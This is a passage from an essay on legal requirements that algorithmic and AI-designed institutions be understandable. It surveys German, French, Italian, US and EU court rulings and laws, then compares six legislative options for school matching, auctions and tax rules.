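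This requirement is strict about checking results but allows complicated software. With a good paper record, voters wouldn't need to understand the machine's program. If the same standard applied to school places, a published cutoff might help a district meet it, but an expert's report on rerunning a neural network would not be enough. However, the court based the standard on the special role of elections, so it doesn't automatically extend to schools.

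### Understanding how votes become seats

In 2023 the same court had to decide how much voters need to understand about the voting rule. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and a second for a party. Suppose a party's share of the second votes entitles it to 40 seats in one state, but its candidates win 45 districts there. Germans call the five extra seats overhang seats. Parliament used to add seats for other parties to restore proportionality, and by 2017 it had grown to 709 members, compared with the standard 598.

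A 2020 reform left up to three overhang seats without compensation and let a party's extra seats in one state partly reduce its seats in others. To apply it, officials had to enlarge parliament step by step until every party had at least the number of seats the law guaranteed it.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023) reports that the judges upheld the reform by five votes to three. The majority accepted that voters probably couldn't understand the details from the law's text alone. It found this acceptable because the provisions mainly addressed election officials, who could apply them, and because voters could get reliable information about the general effect of their votes, including from detailed model calculations published by the Federal Returning Officer.

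The three dissenting judges thought voters must be able to see from the law itself how their votes may affect the result. They said that parliament could choose a complex system only if it set it out in provisions voters could understand, and that it could not rely on someone else to explain them.

Emanuel Towfigh, a law professor who gave expert evidence, took a different view. According to *Third Party Expert at the German Federal Constitutional Court on Electoral Law*, he said legislation couldn't be simple enough for every citizen and people sometimes have to seek advice. But he doubted whether even experts could still understand the electoral law.

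This case is a closer precedent for AI-designed institutions than most, because it concerned the design of a mechanism rather than one person's result. The majority's reasoning might protect an AI-designed seat formula that officials could read and apply. It gives less support to a neural network, because the judges worked out what each disputed sentence of the law meant, and a network's parameters contain no sentences.

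### France and rules that rewrite themselves

French law allows public authorities to make some decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm. Opponents of the law argued that a learning algorithm could change its own rules, so officials wouldn't know which rules had produced a decision. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, upheld the law because it contained several safeguards:

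- The authority must tell people that an algorithm produced the decision and explain its main features if they ask. If the authority can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on the algorithm alone.
- People must be able to appeal to the authority, which can't rely on the algorithm alone when it reconsiders the decision.
- A fully automated decision can't use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin or health.
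- The authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case.

The last safeguard bars an authority from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. A school network that retrained itself every night without review would break this rule, but one that officials validated and froze before families applied might not.

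The network would still have to be explainable. French regulations entitle people to learn how much an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used, which parameters and weights it applied to their case, and what operations it performed. A school district could easily disclose the weights in a points formula. Listing a network's million parameters would meet the requirement to disclose parameters, but probably not the requirement that the information be intelligible.

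France also shows how a rule against automated decisions can make another part of an institution less transparent. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes APB, a system that began assigning university places in 2011. When a non-selective course had too many applicants, an algorithm ranked them by home region, the order of their preferences and their family situation, then broke ties by lottery. Applicants who complained got a standard letter with no information about how the algorithm worked.

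In 2017 the French data protection authority ordered the education ministry to correct both the full automation and the lack of information. The following year, France replaced APB with Parcoursup, a platform where each university ranks its own applicants. The ministry published the national algorithm, but students couldn't learn from it why a university had ranked them where it did. Many universities used spreadsheets to rank applicants and didn't have to publish the weights. One senator complained that France was replacing a criticised algorithm that was at least national with somewhat opaque local ones.

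In 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel allowed universities to keep their deliberations secret, but required them to publish, after each admissions round, the criteria they had used and how far they had relied on algorithms. Rejected applicants could also ask how a university had weighted its criteria. Both duties apply after the decision, which is too late to help a student choose where to apply.

### Knowable rules in Italy and secret scores in Houston

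After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts. It sent some far from home or to types of school they hadn't asked for, and they couldn't find out why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled that people must be able to know the rule such an algorithm applies. *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (Desantis, 2019) discusses the court's description of the algorithm as a digital administrative act, which brings it under the ordinary law on official decisions.

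The court wanted people to be able to find out who created the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reached decisions, and which priorities and data it used. A judge also had to be able to review whether the rule was reasonable. The court held that the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts.

Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* identifies three principles in Italian case law: transparency, non-discrimination, and "non-exclusivity", which means an algorithm shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. Transparency would be the hardest of these to satisfy with a neural matching network. Its developers could document who built it and what data they used, but a judge would struggle to say what priorities it had learned.

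The school district in Houston, Texas, judged teachers partly by how much their students' test scores had improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings using secret software. For some years these ratings made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The teachers' union sued, and in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), the judge refused to dismiss its claim that teachers had no fair way to challenge their ratings. The US Constitution protects many public employees against losing their jobs without due process, which in Texas includes being told the reasons in enough detail that they can show any mistake. SAS wouldn't disclose its software even to the district, which never checked the ratings. An expert for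 the teachers had much better access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the ratings.

The district also told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one person's rating without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers' ratings. A school district that assigns children to schools by deferred acceptance would face a similar problem if it discovered a mistake in one child's record.

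The judge rejected the union's other claims, including one that the system was too vague to show teachers how to earn a better rating. The ruling therefore supported a right for teachers to check their own results, but not a right to know how to improve them. If SAS had published its software and given teachers' experts the data, the system might have met the court's standard even if no teacher understood it.

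The two sides settled that October without going to trial (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The district agreed not to use the ratings to dismiss teachers who couldn't independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, published by the AFT, the national teachers' union. The opinion is influential, but it doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

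### What counts as an explanation in the EU

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in the case Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why.

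The court said the credit-scoring company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, but it could be enough to show how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company said this information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

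A district could meet this standard by telling Ruth that she would have got into Ash if she had lived 200 metres closer, as long as this was true of the network it used. She wouldn't learn how the network worked. This interpretation makes the right more useful to ordinary people, but a list of changes that would have helped one applicant doesn't show whether the whole rule is fair.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more situations, because it applies even if a person makes the final decision. If a decision based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems significantly affects someone in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those that assign people to schools or assess whether they qualify for essential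 public benefits. Advertising auctions and the design of tax schedules are not listed.

Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on them in 2026. They postpone the rules that classify and regulate these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but don't change the date of Article 86. The right therefore formally applies before December 2027, but lawyers can dispute whether it has much practical effect until the classification rules are in force.

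It is also unclear whether the Act applies to an institution that AI designed but doesn't run. The Act's definition of an AI system covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. A short program written by a language model and run by officials fits neither description well.

Most of these rights belong to people who have already received a decision. Suppose a school network gives so much weight to distance that few poor children get into good schools. Omar's parents could learn that he would have got in if they had lived closer, but that wouldn't give them a right to find out who chose the weight or to have it changed. Families planning to apply next year wouldn't yet have a right to any explanation. To give them that right, a legislature would have to regulate the rule itself, preferably before anyone is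 subject to it.

### Six ways to write a requirement

The simplest option is to test whether people understand the rule. An independent statistics office could give the official leaflet and a short test to a random sample of participants, and the rule would qualify if, say, 80% of them passed. Even deferred acceptance might fail, since people given the best description in Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment averaged only 71%. The office should also tell participants what each option is worth to them and check whether they report their preferences truthfully, because some people pass a test and still misreport.

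An operator that ran its own test could ask easy questions, survey only well-educated parents, or run several small surveys and publish the best result. Suppose the law requires 80% of parents to understand a rule well enough to pass, but only 75% do. A survey of 50 parents would still reach 80% about a quarter of the time, and at least one of four such surveys would reach it about 70% of the time. A single survey of 400 parents would reach it about 1% of the time.

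The law could instead require a proof, based only on what the operator has told participants, that the action it recommends is best for them. This partial-description test extends Li's theorem, which identifies when people can recognise their best choice without knowing the whole rule. Mathematicians or a proof checker could verify the proof. The operator could cheat by making a promise that nobody can check, or by publishing a thousand-page description that supports the proof but that no participant will read. The law should therefore limit the length of the description and require that participants, or someone acting for them, be able to detect a broken promise. It should also specify whom the proof covers, such as families with only one child.

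An auditability threshold would cap the number of people's records needed to expose a departure from the announced rule. Experts could calculate this number before the rule took effect. But in school admissions, deferred acceptance would fail a threshold of two, while immediate acceptance would pass even though it rewards families for misreporting their preferences. A district could also pass by adopting a rule so loose that hardly any admission would depart from it, such as one that lets a principal admit anyone she considers suitable. A threshold therefore makes sense only if the law first requires a definite rule. The law could also offer an alternative to the threshold, such as letting each family check its result against a cutoff and giving an independent auditor all the records.

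Expert review with published findings is better suited to complicated rules. A public audit office could examine the objective, run the program on real and invented cases, and look for groups who lose out. An operator could still choose a friendly reviewer, limit what the reviewer may ask, publish findings that nobody can follow, or submit one version of the program and use another. The law could therefore have the audit office choose the reviewers, guarantee them full access, require a short public summary, and let them compare the reviewed file with the one in use. Germany's court rejected this kind of protection for elections, but it would have been a large improvement in Houston, where the district itself couldn't examine the software.

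A legislature could also increase the duties as the stakes rise and as it becomes harder for people to leave:

- A company that runs an advertising auction might only have to publish accurate bidding advice and allow an outside audit.
- A school district might also have to publish its priorities before families apply and give each family a way to check its result.
- A tax authority might also have to let people calculate in advance how much they would owe, and give legislators a rule they could read and amend.

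This is close to Vredenburgh's view that explanations should depend on what an institution can do to people. The legislature would define the categories, and courts would settle disputes about them. An operator could try to avoid the stricter duties by calling its system advisory. Houston's district said it hadn't dismissed teachers solely because of their ratings, but the judge found evidence that it had. Whether a system counts as advisory should therefore depend on how often officials depart from its recommendations, and whether they have the time and information to do so. Officials who accept 99.9% of recommendations after a few seconds each are probably not making the decisions themselves.

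Under the last option, permission to use a rule would expire, perhaps after three years, unless elected representatives renewed it. Before the vote, an independent evaluator would report on measures the legislature chose when it adopted the rule. This would help with systems that change over time, especially if major retraining also required a new vote. But representatives could renew the rule without reading the report, or find that no alternative was ready. Expiry can also end something useful because of an unrelated political dispute. The US Congress let the FCC's general authority to auction spectrum lapse in March 2023 and didn't restore it until July 2025.

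### Applying the options to three rules

Three example rules already exist in some form. The first is a neural auction for advertising that, like GemNet, offers each bidder prices computed only from other people's bids. The second is a school match that uses deferred acceptance, unlimited lists and published cutoffs. The third is a clock auction like the FCC's, which relies on software that bidders can't see.

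| Option | Neural-network auction | School match with published cutoffs | Clock auction with hidden optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test | Bidders may learn to bid honestly, but not why they face their prices | Parents can probably use a cutoff, but many may not see why honest ranking is best | Owners of one station should understand when to quit |
| Partial-description test | Passes only if someone can verify that a bidder's own bid doesn't affect the prices they face | Passes if someone can verify that a family's own list doesn't change its menu | Passes for owners of one station, but not for owners of several |
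| Auditability threshold of two people | Fails | Fails, although families can catch some mistakes alone | Fails, because two owners can compare offers but can't check the software's decisions |
| Expert review | Experts can rerun the network, but can't fully explain its prices | Experts can rerun the match and explain each step | Experts can check the decisions if the operator keeps full records |
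| Duties that rise with the stakes | Light, if advertisers can go elsewhere | Heavy, because few families can leave | Lighter for owners, who can refuse to sell, than for the government that spends public money |
| Expiry unless re-approved | Useful, especially after retraining | Useful between admission rounds | Little use for a single auction |

The operator of the hidden software would need to keep unusually good records of each search, including how long it took and why it stopped. The FCC froze an offer whenever its software ran out of time. Without such records, an auditor with a faster computer might find a channel that the software had missed and wrongly conclude that someone had cheated.

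The table also shows why a law shouldn't rely on one test. Under a law based only on the partial-description test, the clock auction could pass even though a station owner couldn't check a suspicious freeze. A law based only on an auditability threshold would reject all three rules, including the school match, which has the best explanations for individual results. A legislature should first decide which kind of understanding it wants to protect. Comprehension and partial-description tests suit a right to know what to do, while cutoffs and audits suit a right to check results. Neither kind of test protects people against a bad objective, so the legislature would also have to publish the objective and vote on it.

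### When a rule fails

A requirement needs a consequence for breaking it, and the court cases offer several. Germany stopped using its voting machines but kept the parliament elected partly with them. French authorities can't base decisions solely on an algorithm they can't explain, though they may still use it as an aid. *Houston Court Throws Out VAM* (2017) reports the judge's view that the proper remedy for secret ratings was to overturn the policy, which would have protected the teachers without forcing SAS to publish its software.

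Cancelling every result may do more harm than the original failure. If New York discovered in June that its matching network had failed an audit, it couldn't easily take back places from 68,000 children. The law could let most of those places stand, require the city to help children harmed by a proven error, and ban the network from the next round.

The city would then need another procedure. If it hadn't kept one ready, officials would be under pressure to excuse the failure and use the network again. A law could prevent this by requiring every district that adopts an opaque rule to maintain a simpler one, test it each year and switch to it automatically if the opaque rule fails.
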